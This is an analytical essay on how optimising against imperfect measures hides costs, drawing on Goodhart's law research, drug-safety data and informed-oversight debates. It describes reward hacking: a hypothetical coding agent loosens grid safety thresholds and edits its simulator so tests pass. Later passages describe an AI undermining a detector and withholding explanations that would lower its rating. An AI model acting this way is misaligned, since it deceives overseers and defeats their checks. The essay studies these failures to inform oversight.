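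Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at the lowest level it can reach. If an unmentioned attribute were above that level, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

The second theorem shows that this is bad for the person if, for every $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. The robot then eventually lowers the person's utility to any given level, however low, provided that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum. Compactness is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. Diminishing returns are the natural way to get compactness, because each extra unit of a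 listed attribute is worth less while the sacrifice it requires grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The system is scored only on revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and no attribute can fall below zero. Utility is then 18.8. If the system raises revenue and engagement evenly, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero.

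For options that already use everything available, this implies a positive $\rho$, since getting more of what the overseer asked for means getting less of something else. The vinyl-lined pipes in New England may be an example, since a longer drying time would presumably have left less solvent but raised the price. But many situations have slack. Reducing corrosion often reduces lead in the water too, so a city with badly corroding pipes could improve both.

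The theorem also applies only in the limit of endless optimisation, and it can't be used to predict when things will go wrong. In the recommendation example, the early changes made everyone better off. Approving one lining is not endless optimisation, so the theorem does not show that it will leave a city worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, so any gain in its score is a real gain, though they concede that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes. In the second, the person keeps changing the score so that it always lists the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. That guarantee ends once the listed attributes matter no more than the most important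 unlisted one. Without the assumption that the robot wastes nothing, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if the score lists the most and least important attributes and the robot holds the rest constant.

These remedies work for attributes that the person can see but can't fit into the score. At each step the person looks at the state of the world and works out what matters most. Nobody in New England could have made the solvent a priority before they knew it was there.

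### Goodhart's law and rare disasters

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the law's mechanisms, which separates harmless drift between measure and goal from optimisation that targets the gap. The selection formula applies even when nothing targets the gap. An AI that knows what will lower its rating and leaves it out could produce worse results than the formula suggests.

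The harm depends heavily on rare, very large costs. Suppose the net value of ordinary candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of \$1 million, and none of them has a hidden cost. But one candidate in 10,000 shows an extra \$10 million in savings because it leaves out something essential, and that omission will later cost \$20 million. The AI again picks the candidate with the largest visible saving.

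| Candidates searched | Expected net value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | \$1.5 million |
| 100 | \$2.4 million |
| 1,000 | \$2.0 million |
| 10,000 | −\$4.7 million |

A search of 100 candidates almost never includes a disastrous design. A search of 10,000 includes at least one about 63% of the time, and when it does, it almost certainly picks one. The correlation between benefit and hidden cost across this pool is only 0.1, and the straight-line formula would give an expected net value of about \$3.8 million at 10,000 candidates. That estimate is wrong because the formula assumes that hidden costs follow a bell curve.

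Several mathematicians and AI researchers have worked out when this happens. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. For an option, the measure is the visible benefit, the goal is the benefit minus the hidden cost, and the discrepancy is the hidden cost. The answer depends on the *tail* of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. Adult heights have light tails, so nobody is three times as tall as the average, while wealth has heavy tails, so some people are a million times richer than the average.

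Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assume that the goal is independent of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. If the discrepancy has light enough tails and the goal has no upper limit, selecting harder on the measure raises the goal without bound. If the discrepancy has heavy tails and the goal has sufficiently lighter ones, extreme selection ends up no better than picking at random, because an enormous score most likely comes from an enormous discrepancy.

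Heavy tails can also make further selection harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy between measure and goal follows a power law (a common kind of heavy tail), the goal can rise and then fall back as selection gets stricter. They suggest a rough rule for how strict selection can safely be. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selection should be no stricter than keeping about the top half of candidates. A correlation of 0.99 allows keeping only the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

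El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms with a measure that underestimated how addictive the recommendations were. The measure's correlation with the true goal was 0.8, which most people would consider good. The algorithm with the best measured score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available algorithm scored 56,539. They call this result suggestive and don't treat it as evidence about real systems.

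Hidden cost and net value are unlikely to be independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They find a *benign* Goodhart's law when the goal (here, net value) and the discrepancy (here, hidden cost) are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. The measure gradually stops distinguishing between the top candidates, but the goal keeps rising. The first example in this section, with $\sigma_C$ at \$1 million, meets this condition. With $\sigma_C$ at \$5 million, the variance of net value is 23 and that of hidden cost is 25 (in squared millions of dollars), so the condition fails, and net value falls.

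Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a *strong* case, in which the discrepancy has heavy tails and tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection then pushes the goal towards its lowest possible value. In their example, a lighter tail makes this happen faster, because a large discrepancy then goes with an even smaller goal. An overseer would therefore need to know which options have the large hidden costs, as well as how thick the tail is.

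There is little evidence on which case applies to real options. Kwa and colleagues tested two models that score language-model answers, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. This is somewhat reassuring about chatbots, but it is weak evidence about physical systems such as water pipes. The harm from unnoticed side effects in the physical world seems more likely to be heavy-tailed, since most of them do little damage and a few, such as a carcinogen in a city's water, do a great deal.

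### Searching less

If wide search can turn a gain into a loss, one response is to search less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for this formally in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A *consequentialist* objective scores outcomes and ignores how the AI reached them. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid and gets credit for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from an agent good enough to find this solution, since an incompetent one could do little harm here because nobody would accept its code.

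Anyone can patch the score against that trick once they have seen it, but there are too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes a safe score must contain. In their simplest case, let $q$ be the share of outcomes that are safe, $p$ the chance that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome, and $v$ the average performance that counts as acceptable, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of bits is at least

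$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

The bracket measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ is there because the agent may be unable to reach that outcome, so the score has to pick out enough other safe outcomes to fall back on.

If $p$ and $q$ are both one in a million and $v$ is 0.5, the bound is about nine million bits, or roughly a megabyte, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues get an impractically large figure because they suppose describing a single outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of fallbacks. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, so an agent that learned it is bad to poison Boston would learn nothing about whether it is bad to poison Providence.

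They relax this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that the bound stays about as large because the outcomes in a group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That seems doubtful for broad groups, because a capable agent can nearly always find some outcome in which nobody gets poisoned. When it can, $p$ is close to 1 and the bound shrinks.

Marklund and colleagues call their more hopeful result Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent must balance its score against staying close to a default way of behaving, and some of the equally good defaults would in fact turn out better than others. Then for any amount of information above zero, there is a score containing that much information, and a strength of constraint, with which the agent beats the default on average. So a limited agent can be useful with a crude score that would make an unlimited agent catastrophic. But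 the theorem shows only that such a setting exists, not how to find it, and the improvement could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also assume that the designer fixes the score in advance, and they expect that updating it over time would do better.

The right amount of search is easier to find when the true results are known. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study language models that write $n$ answers and return the one with the highest score. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows steady improvement as well as a rise and fall. Their algorithm for locating the turning point needs a sample of answers with both measured and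 true scores. Such a sample is feasible for mathematics problems, but the true scores for hidden costs may not be known for decades.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They think the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default. The mathematics doesn't establish that, because its results can be benign or disastrous depending on assumptions that nobody has tested on real options.

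Limiting the search can also reduce expected net value. In the first example, with $\sigma_C$ at \$1 million, stopping at ten candidates instead of a million lowers it by \$2.3 million. With $\sigma_C$ at \$5 million, the best number of candidates is one. With the rare disastrous designs, it is between ten and a few thousand. An overseer who sees only the benefits can't tell these situations apart. One way to build in a limit without choosing $n$ directly is to use a *quantilizer*, which picks at random among the higher-scoring of the actions that people might ordinarily take.

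It is also unclear what $n$ would be for a real AI. The formulas assume independent candidates, but an AI that designs a lining will usually take a promising polymer and adjust it repeatedly. A million variations on one polymer are equivalent to far fewer than a million independent draws, and if that polymer leaches something harmful, most of the variations probably will too.

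## Whether unfamiliar options carry more hidden harm

The mixed-pool example assumed that unfamiliar options carry \$2 million more hidden cost than familiar ones. If that is roughly true, an AI that searches widely will tend to propose options more dangerous than the average candidate it considers. Otherwise, unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason to reject an option.

### Why experience should make an option safer

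The harms of a familiar option have had time to appear. Water departments have dosed phosphate for decades, so if it poisoned people, somebody would probably have noticed by now and the departments would have stopped. People also learn how to use the products that stay in use, such as how much phosphate is too much or which patients should avoid a drug. Nobody has this experience with Option B, the polymer lining.

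The value of a clean record depends on how quickly harm comes to light. Suppose a share $p$ of new products have a serious hidden harm, and any such harm has a 50% chance of coming to light in each period of $h$ years. If people have used a product for $t$ years and found no serious harm, the chance that it has one is

$$\frac{p\,2^{-t/h}}{p\,2^{-t/h} + 1 - p}$$

The table shows this chance when $p$ is 20%.

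| Years of use with no harm found | Chance of a hidden harm if $h$ = 7 years | If $h$ = 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 11% | 17.5% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 9% |

Based on the earlier study of 548 American drugs, seven years is a plausible half-life for the harms of medicines. The true half-life could be longer, because the study covered only harms that were eventually found.

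### Familiar products that hid harm for decades

With a half-life of 30 years, a product still has a 9% chance of serious harm after 40 years of clean use. Leaded petrol and asbestos were real products like this. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Builders used asbestos through most of the twentieth century, and the cancers it causes usually take decades to appear. Both products were very familiar by 1950, so an overseer who trusted familiar options would have approved them.

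Some of the harm was visible early. Workers who made the lead additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors described lungs scarred by asbestos in the same decade. But by the time researchers worked out what everyday exposure did to the public, whole industries depended on the products.

Harm from medicines can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports a median of 18 years between a medicine's launch and its first withdrawal, and for a quarter of the medicines the gap was 34 years or more. For those launched after 1960, the median was 10 years. Better monitoring presumably explains some of the drop, but not all of it, because a drug launched in 2000 hasn't been around long enough to be withdrawn after 34 years.

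Another reason to doubt the link between unfamiliarity and hidden harm is that people often invent a new product because the old one is harmful. A city that replaced its lead pipes with copper was right to give up a very familiar material for a less familiar one. An overseer who compares only hidden harms will miss this reason to switch, because the old product's harm may be large and well known.

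### A higher average or a wider range

Calling unfamiliar options riskier could mean that they do more harm on average, or that their harm is harder to predict. Suppose Option A, the phosphate dose, will certainly cost the city \$1 million in river clean-up, while Option B has a 10% chance of a side effect that costs \$10 million and a 90% chance of no side effects. The expected cost is \$1 million either way, but only Option B's cost is uncertain.

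Whether the uncertainty matters depends on what the city can do about it. If a \$10 million bill would bankrupt the water department, or if the harm is cancer, Option B is worse. But if the city could catch the leaching early and replace the lining for \$2 million, the expected cost of Option B would fall to \$0.2 million, making it the better choice. Uncertainty also makes a wide search more dangerous when options with larger visible benefits tend to have larger hidden harms, as in the earlier example where hidden harms varied more.

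Everyone agrees that people know less about unfamiliar options, but there is disagreement about whether these options also do more harm on average. That can be tested against records of past harm.

### Serious reactions to novel drugs

Medicines offer the best test, because regulators grade how new each drug is and keep records of the harm it does. The FDA rates each application to sell a drug in the United States as *priority* or *standard*. Priority goes to drugs likely to be a significant advance on existing treatments, and several researchers have used the rating as a measure of novelty.

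The economist Mary Olson examined this question in *Are novel drugs more risky for patients than less novel drugs?* (2004). According to Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, she found that priority drugs approved in the early 1990s posed a greater risk of serious adverse reactions than standard drugs approved in the same period. Serious reactions were those that killed patients or put them in hospital.

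Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, found the same for drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. She controlled for how much people used each drug, which conditions it treated, the patients' age and sex, whether the drug carried a boxed warning, and when it went on sale abroad. The data covered 310 drugs and 96,751 serious reactions within two years of approval, including 17,797 deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

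Grabowski and Wang studied 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002 and counted reports of serious reactions in the year of launch and the two years after it. In their first year of sales, priority drugs averaged 89 reports and standard drugs 29. Some difference was to be expected because priority drugs also sold more on average. But after Grabowski and Wang adjusted for sales, type of disease, patients' age and sex, boxed warnings, time on sale abroad and several other factors, priority drugs still had about 2.6 times as many reports as standard drugs. Biological drugs, which they treated as another novel group, had about 3.5 times as many as chemical ones.

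These studies count all serious reactions, including those that everyone expected, so a ratio of 2.6 is weaker evidence that new drugs carry more hidden harm than it sounds. For example, the FDA gave the breast cancer drug Herceptin a priority rating and approved it in 1998 after less than five months, with a boxed warning about heart failure. In two later trials, 2.9% to 4.1% of patients on Herceptin had severe heart failure or died of heart problems within three years, compared with 0% to 0.8% of patients not on it. Herceptin also halved the risk that the cancer would come back. The heart failures are serious reactions to a novel drug, but they were not hidden, because the FDA had warned doctors about them from the start.

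Like Herceptin, 24% of priority drugs and 44% of those with accelerated approval had boxed warnings at launch, compared with only 5% of standard drugs. Six of the eight drugs with the most serious reactions per unit sold also had such a warning from the start. Grabowski and Wang's adjustment for boxed warnings can remove only some of this problem, because a yes-or-no variable doesn't record how dangerous the expected side effect was.

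Priority drugs also tend to go to sicker patients, who are more likely to end up in hospital whatever they take. Adjusting for the type of disease helps, but two cancer drugs can be given to very different patients. As an example of how much the disease can matter, HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics* reports that drugs for psychiatric illness had 3.8 times the comparison rate of later safety events in research by Downing and colleagues.

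Doctors may also watch new drugs more closely. The reports are voluntary, and Grabowski and Wang acknowledge that scientific curiosity might lead doctors to report more reactions to a novel drug. The FDA encourages this because it set up the reporting system mainly to catch unexpected harms.

### Harms that came to light after approval

A better measure of hidden harm would count only harms that regulators did not know about at approval. Mol, Arnardottir and colleagues (2013) used such a measure in *Post-approval safety issues with innovative drugs*. They followed all 279 new drugs approved through Europe's centralised procedure from 1999 to 2011 and recorded when regulators first warned doctors about a new serious safety issue or withdrew the drug. They also graded each drug by how innovative it was.

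| Level of innovation | Drugs | Drugs with a new serious safety issue | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 59 | 15 (25%) | 1.76 (0.82–3.77) |
| Moderate | 63 | 13 (21%) | 1.61 (0.76–3.41) |
| Modest | 34 | 8 (24%) | 1.25 (0.51–3.06) |
| Not innovative | 123 | 17 (14%) | 1 |

A hazard ratio of 1.76 means that, at any given time, an important innovation was 76% more likely than a non-innovative drug to have its first safety issue. But the confidence interval runs from a slightly lower risk to almost four times the risk. Mol and colleagues conclude that more innovation was "not clearly related" to more safety issues.

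That summary is fair, but it's easy to misread as evidence of no link. A study would need about 200 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 14%. Mol and colleagues could not add more drugs because they had already included every one approved through the procedure in thirteen years. The adjusted ratios also fall steadily as the drugs become less innovative, which is what a real link would produce.

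Popularity could explain part of the difference. A drug that harms 1 user in 10,000 will produce about 100 cases if a million people use it, but about two if 20,000 do. Regulators will probably notice 100 cases and miss two. An important innovation that many doctors prescribe could therefore look worse than an obscure drug that is just as dangerous.

Other researchers count a drug as novel if it is *first-in-class*, meaning it works through a mechanism no earlier drug used. This definition is closer to unfamiliarity than a priority rating is. *How Safe and Innovative Are First-in-Class Drugs Approved by Health Canada* covers 292 drugs approved from 1997 to 2012. Of the 98 first-in-class drugs, 33 (34%) later received a serious safety warning or left the market, compared with 49 of the other 194 (25%). The difference could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.08). The paper treats this as no difference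 in safety, which is too strong a conclusion because the difference is in the same direction as the European result.

Novelty does not reliably predict which drugs will fail. Eleven of the Canadian drugs left the market for safety reasons, and six of those, including the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), were not first-in-class.

In American data, the link between a drug being the first in its class and later safety problems depends on which harms are counted. *Post‐marketing safety‐related regulatory actions on first‐in‐class drugs* (Ikeda, Kaneko and Narukawa, 2020) counted new boxed warnings and safety withdrawals among drugs approved from 2003 to 2013. The odds of such an action were 0.96 times as high for first-in-class drugs as for other drugs, which is no sign of a link. But some of these actions involved allergies, and others applied to a whole class of similar drugs. When the study counted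 only harms specific to one drug, the odds were 2.06 times as high for first-in-class drugs (1.20 to 3.55).

Leaving out class-wide warnings, as in the second result, makes some sense. When a regulator finds a problem with one drug and puts the same warning on five similar, later drugs, each of the five is counted as having a harm that the first drug may have revealed. Excluding these warnings corrects for this, but it may also bias the comparison the other way. A drug with no similar drugs can't receive a class-wide warning, so more of its harms will count as specific to it. The true ratio could easily lie between the two results.

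Lack of evidence differs from lack of precedent, because a drug can work in a familiar way and still reach patients after very little testing. In *Additional safety risk to exceptionally approved drugs in Europe?*, Arnardottir, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues compared drugs that Europe approved on limited data with those that went through the standard process. The hazard ratio for a serious safety letter was 0.94, with an interval from 0.40 to 2.20. The ratio of 2.2 that Downing and colleagues found for accelerated approvals is at the upper limit of that interval, so the European result doesn't show that approving drugs on limited data is safe.

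### What use abroad reveals

If inexperience is the problem, a drug should be safer when people elsewhere have already used it for years. Grabowski and Wang found that a drug that went on sale abroad a year before its American launch had about 20 fewer serious reports a year than one that launched in the United States first, compared with an average of 60. The length of the delay mattered, but launching abroad first made no clear difference by itself.

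Olson returned to the question in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (2013), which covers drugs approved from 1990 to 2004. Drugs with more years of use abroad again had fewer serious reactions in the United States. She takes this as evidence that foreign experience gives American doctors and regulators information they can use to reduce the risk.

This is the best evidence that inexperience itself causes some of the harm. Time on sale abroad measures experience much more directly than a priority rating, which also reflects serious illness and large expected benefits, although the comparison is still not a controlled experiment. Companies may delay the American launch of less urgent drugs, whose patients are healthier to begin with. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from learning and how much from selection, since a drug that harmed many people in its first years in Europe might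 never reach America.

However, Olson also found that drugs that launched first in the United States, with no foreign record, had fewer serious reactions than drugs that launched first abroad. Among novel drugs, the estimated difference is about 40%. She calls this surprising and suggests that companies may choose the United States first when their application is strong. If so, the quality of a new product can outweigh its lack of a record.

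Grabowski and Wang also found no sign that the gap between novel and ordinary drugs narrowed as the drugs spent longer on the market. If doctors' inexperience were the main reason for the extra reactions, the gap would probably have narrowed somewhat. Three years may be too short for that, or much of the gap may come from strong drugs and very ill patients, which experience doesn't change.

Olson's results suggest that when a city is considering a lining its engineers have not used, a record of the lining's use in other countries is worth having.

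### What happened when researchers tried an AI's ideas

There is much less evidence about options that an AI proposes. The most relevant experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested research ideas for improving how people prompt language models. Human experts wrote some of the ideas and an AI agent wrote the rest. Expert reviewers scored the ideas before anyone carried them out. Then 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea, assigned at random within the topics they knew. Another group of experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

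The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure as proposals, but lower on every measure once the projects were done. With only 43 projects, that final gap could be chance. But the AI ideas' scores also fell further than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is too large to be chance. For effectiveness, the AI ideas lost nearly two points, while the human ideas hardly changed.

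Careless execution doesn't seem to be the reason. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. The researchers had to change some details, and they dropped a planned study with human judges from six of the AI ideas because it would have cost too much. This hurt some projects, since the study was part of what had made them exciting. But the AI ideas' scores still fell further when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

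The scores seem to have fallen mostly because the first reviewers had no experimental results to judge. They often assumed that a method would work, and one wrote that an idea would deserve publication if the experiments showed a significant improvement. The later reviewers, who had the results, could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative or hadn't been compared with earlier work. For most measures, the scores given before the experiments were only weakly related to those given afterwards.

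This is evidence that experts overrate the benefits of an AI's ideas, not that the ideas carry hidden harm. A prompting method that doesn't work wastes a researcher's time and does little other damage. Reviewers did notice some weaknesses only after the work was done, including high demands for computing power, which may be a sign of hidden drawbacks. But nobody measured the ideas' side effects. The trial also corrected the overrating.

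The results are also dated, because the AI agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Much stronger models may be better at predicting which of their ideas will work.

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas on paper, but not after the ideas had been carried out, perhaps because some had only looked new. An AI's idea is not necessarily unfamiliar. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers, identified earlier work that had probably inspired each one, and asked nine language models to propose a new idea from the same starting point. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas.

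Combining known methods is fairly familiar, and the models did it repeatedly. However, Chen and colleagues asked for one idea at a time, and a wide search for the most extreme result would probably return stranger ideas. A combination can also have side effects that its parts don't, as with a lining that breaks down only in water that is both warm and high in chlorine.

### Code that nobody undid

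Software companies now approve many changes written by AI, so one might look there for hidden harm. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The researchers measured output in pull requests, or proposed changes to a program. By April 2026, ten months later, pull requests per developer had doubled, and AI had written about 90% of them.

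The share of changes that *reverted*, or undid, an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It offers some reassurance, since people would have undone more of the AI's work if it had been breaking the product every week.

But developers revert a change only when somebody notices the harm, and people were looking less closely. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, as automated reviewers took over much of the work. Less human review lets more bad changes through, which should increase reverts, but it also leaves fewer people who know the code well enough to recognise a slow problem and trace it to its cause, which should reduce them. He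 and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

However, the researchers also estimated that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all changes grew 1.8 times. This could mean that AI made it easy to clear a backlog of old bugs or that it was creating new ones, and the researchers could not tell which.

Human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically a smaller share of those that did. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect a few prolific people. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

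None of this evidence compares unusual changes with routine ones, so it can't show whether unfamiliar code is more dangerous. It does show that records of harm depend on how closely people look. The medical data exaggerate the link between unfamiliarity and harm if doctors over-report reactions to new drugs out of curiosity, while the software data could miss such a link if developers barely look at what an AI has written.

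### How far to mark down an unfamiliar option

The medical evidence is consistent with a modest link between unfamiliarity and hidden harm. A serious new harm is probably one to two times as likely to be discovered after approval in a drug with a new mechanism as in one with a familiar mechanism. The larger ratios come from counts of all serious reactions, which include expected harms and are more easily distorted by differences between patients. An overseer who treated every unfamiliar option as several times more dangerous than a familiar one would go well beyond the data.

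The risk of hidden harm seems to depend on how little anyone has used an option. No one has shown that it matters in itself whether an AI proposed it. If a human chemist had proposed Option B, the city would know just as little about what the lining sheds. AI matters indirectly, because it can search so many candidates and a wide search favours unfamiliar ones.

Even a modest link between unfamiliarity and hidden harm can then have a noticeable effect. Suppose 14% of familiar options and 25% of unfamiliar ones have a serious hidden harm, as in the raw European figures. If one candidate in ten is unfamiliar, a candidate picked at random has a 15% chance of having a serious hidden harm. In the earlier example, the winner among 1,000 candidates was unfamiliar 98.5% of the time, so its chance of having one is nearly 25%.

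The difference could be larger for a water lining like Option B, which has had only a month of corrosion tests. Every drug in these studies had already passed through years of laboratory work and human trials, and regulators had rejected many others that looked dangerous. That screening presumably removed more of the harmful novel drugs than of the harmful familiar ones, since people already knew roughly what to expect from familiar drugs.

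## Whether the overseer must understand why an option works

A city that can't wait ten years to see what a new lining sheds might instead refuse the lining unless its engineers understand why it works. In 2019, Christiano and Wei Dai argued about a general version of this rule in the comments on one of Christiano's posts about designing rewards for AI.

Dai asked why an overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale the overseer doesn't understand. This would limit the AI to the overseer's level, but Christiano already planned to raise that level through *amplification*, in which a person judges hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI. The AI could also attach an explanation to each action as a hint for the overseer.

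Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer who insists on understanding every action will never take them. Amplification might not help, because by the time the overseer is strong enough to understand one such action, a stronger AI will have found others that are even harder to understand. He described the same choice on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If an AI backs its design for a particle accelerator with an argument about physics that the overseer can't understand, the overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. Dai's rule would have held medicine back a lot. Aspirin, for example, had been on sale for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

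Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't approve such an action after observing that it works. Christiano answered that the AI might know why the action isn't good even though it looks good. His example is an AI that protects its owner from attack. If the AI earns a reward whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack, it can earn that reward by undermining whatever would have revealed one.

Dai next suggested that overseers ask themselves how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it. Dai acknowledged that they would sometimes approve something harmful, but asked whether they wouldn't make the same mistakes if they decided everything alone. Christiano said no, because people who devise a sophisticated action understand why it works. He made exceptions for people who find a great action by luck and those who run a really powerful search, which he called scary for the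 same reason.

The exception for search seems to matter more than he suggested. A chemist who designs a lining by hand picks each ingredient for a reason, and those reasons keep the design close to what chemists already know. A company that screens a million polymers and keeps the best one has no such reasons, even if people do all the screening.

Christiano also conceded that overseers sometimes expect an action to work because similar actions have worked before, and that this kind of reasoning is too important to leave out. Dai's last objection was that anyone who reasons this way can go wrong even without an AI. Suppose someone with an imperfect attack detector tries various ways to protect a network, and one of them happens to break the detector. The detector then reports no attacks, so the person does much more of it. People who decide for themselves therefore don't always understand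 why their decisions work either.

Dai is right about that. Water departments added phosphate for decades largely because it worked. But his objection is about the case where nobody knows the detector has failed. An AI that knows can choose a method because it fools the detector, and can search through far more methods to find one.

An overseer may fully understand why an option works and still know little about its side effects. The painkiller Vioxx drew on what Vane and later researchers had learned about aspirin. Chemists designed it to block the enzyme involved in pain while sparing a related one that protects the stomach, and they understood very well why it worked. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among the patients taking it.

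### Knowing what the AI knows

Christiano's requirement, which he calls *informed oversight*, differs from Dai's. It requires that the overseer can work out everything the AI knows about how good a proposed action is. In his first example, an AI that has to produce original art could copy an obscure picture and change it a little. The AI would know which picture it had copied, but the overseer might have to search through every picture ever made to find it.

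Let $U(y)$ be the true value of option $y$, and let $K$ be everything the AI knows about it. The overseer's rating should then be

$$\text{rating}(y) = E[\,U(y) \mid K\,]$$

Suppose the new lining would save the city \$3 million, and serious leaching would cost it \$100 million. An overseer who has never thought of leaching values the lining at \$3 million. If the AI puts the chance of serious leaching at 5%, the expected cost is \$5 million and the informed rating is −\$2 million, so the city should refuse the lining. This is the knowing case, which informed oversight would solve.

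Giving the overseer everything the AI knows, $K$, doesn't help in the innocent case, where the AI has never thought of leaching either. $K$ then doesn't include leaching, so the overseer will still value the lining at \$3 million. Christiano didn't intend it to help here. He was worried about an AI that finds actions which look good to the overseer but which the AI itself could tell are bad.

Informed oversight doesn't require the overseer to understand the AI completely. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, the standard way to fit a straight line to data. Hardly anyone could work out the best line by hand, yet the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. A large neural network is harder to oversee, because it can learn complicated regularities that no short hint will convey. Letting the overseer study the same training data might help, but the overseer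 isn't guaranteed to learn as much from it as the network did.

One attempted solution in Arbital's *Informed oversight* is to let the overseer see the AI's thought processes as well as its action. The overseer would then have all the AI's information, but would need to understand something about how the AI thinks to use it.

### Paying for explanations

Another approach is to add a bonus to the AI's score for an informative explanation of its action. But William Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the AI does better to withhold a good explanation when it would lower the overseer's rating of the action.

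Suppose the overseer rates the lining 9 out of 10 without hearing about the leaching, and 3 after hearing about it. The AI gains by explaining the leaching only if the bonus for doing so is more than 6. But if the city sets the bonus at 7, the leaching lining with a frank explanation scores 10, while a harmless lining that rates 9 and has nothing to reveal scores 9. The AI will then propose the leaching lining because disclosing the leaching earns the bonus.

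Saunders's remedy is for the overseer to rate each action before reading its explanation, but after reading all earlier explanations, and to give the bonus only for new information. The first time the AI proposes the leaching lining, it scores 9 plus the bonus. The second time, the overseer already knows about leaching, so the lining scores 3 with no bonus, and the harmless lining scores higher from then on. Since training treats each proposal separately, the AI has no incentive to withhold information for later.

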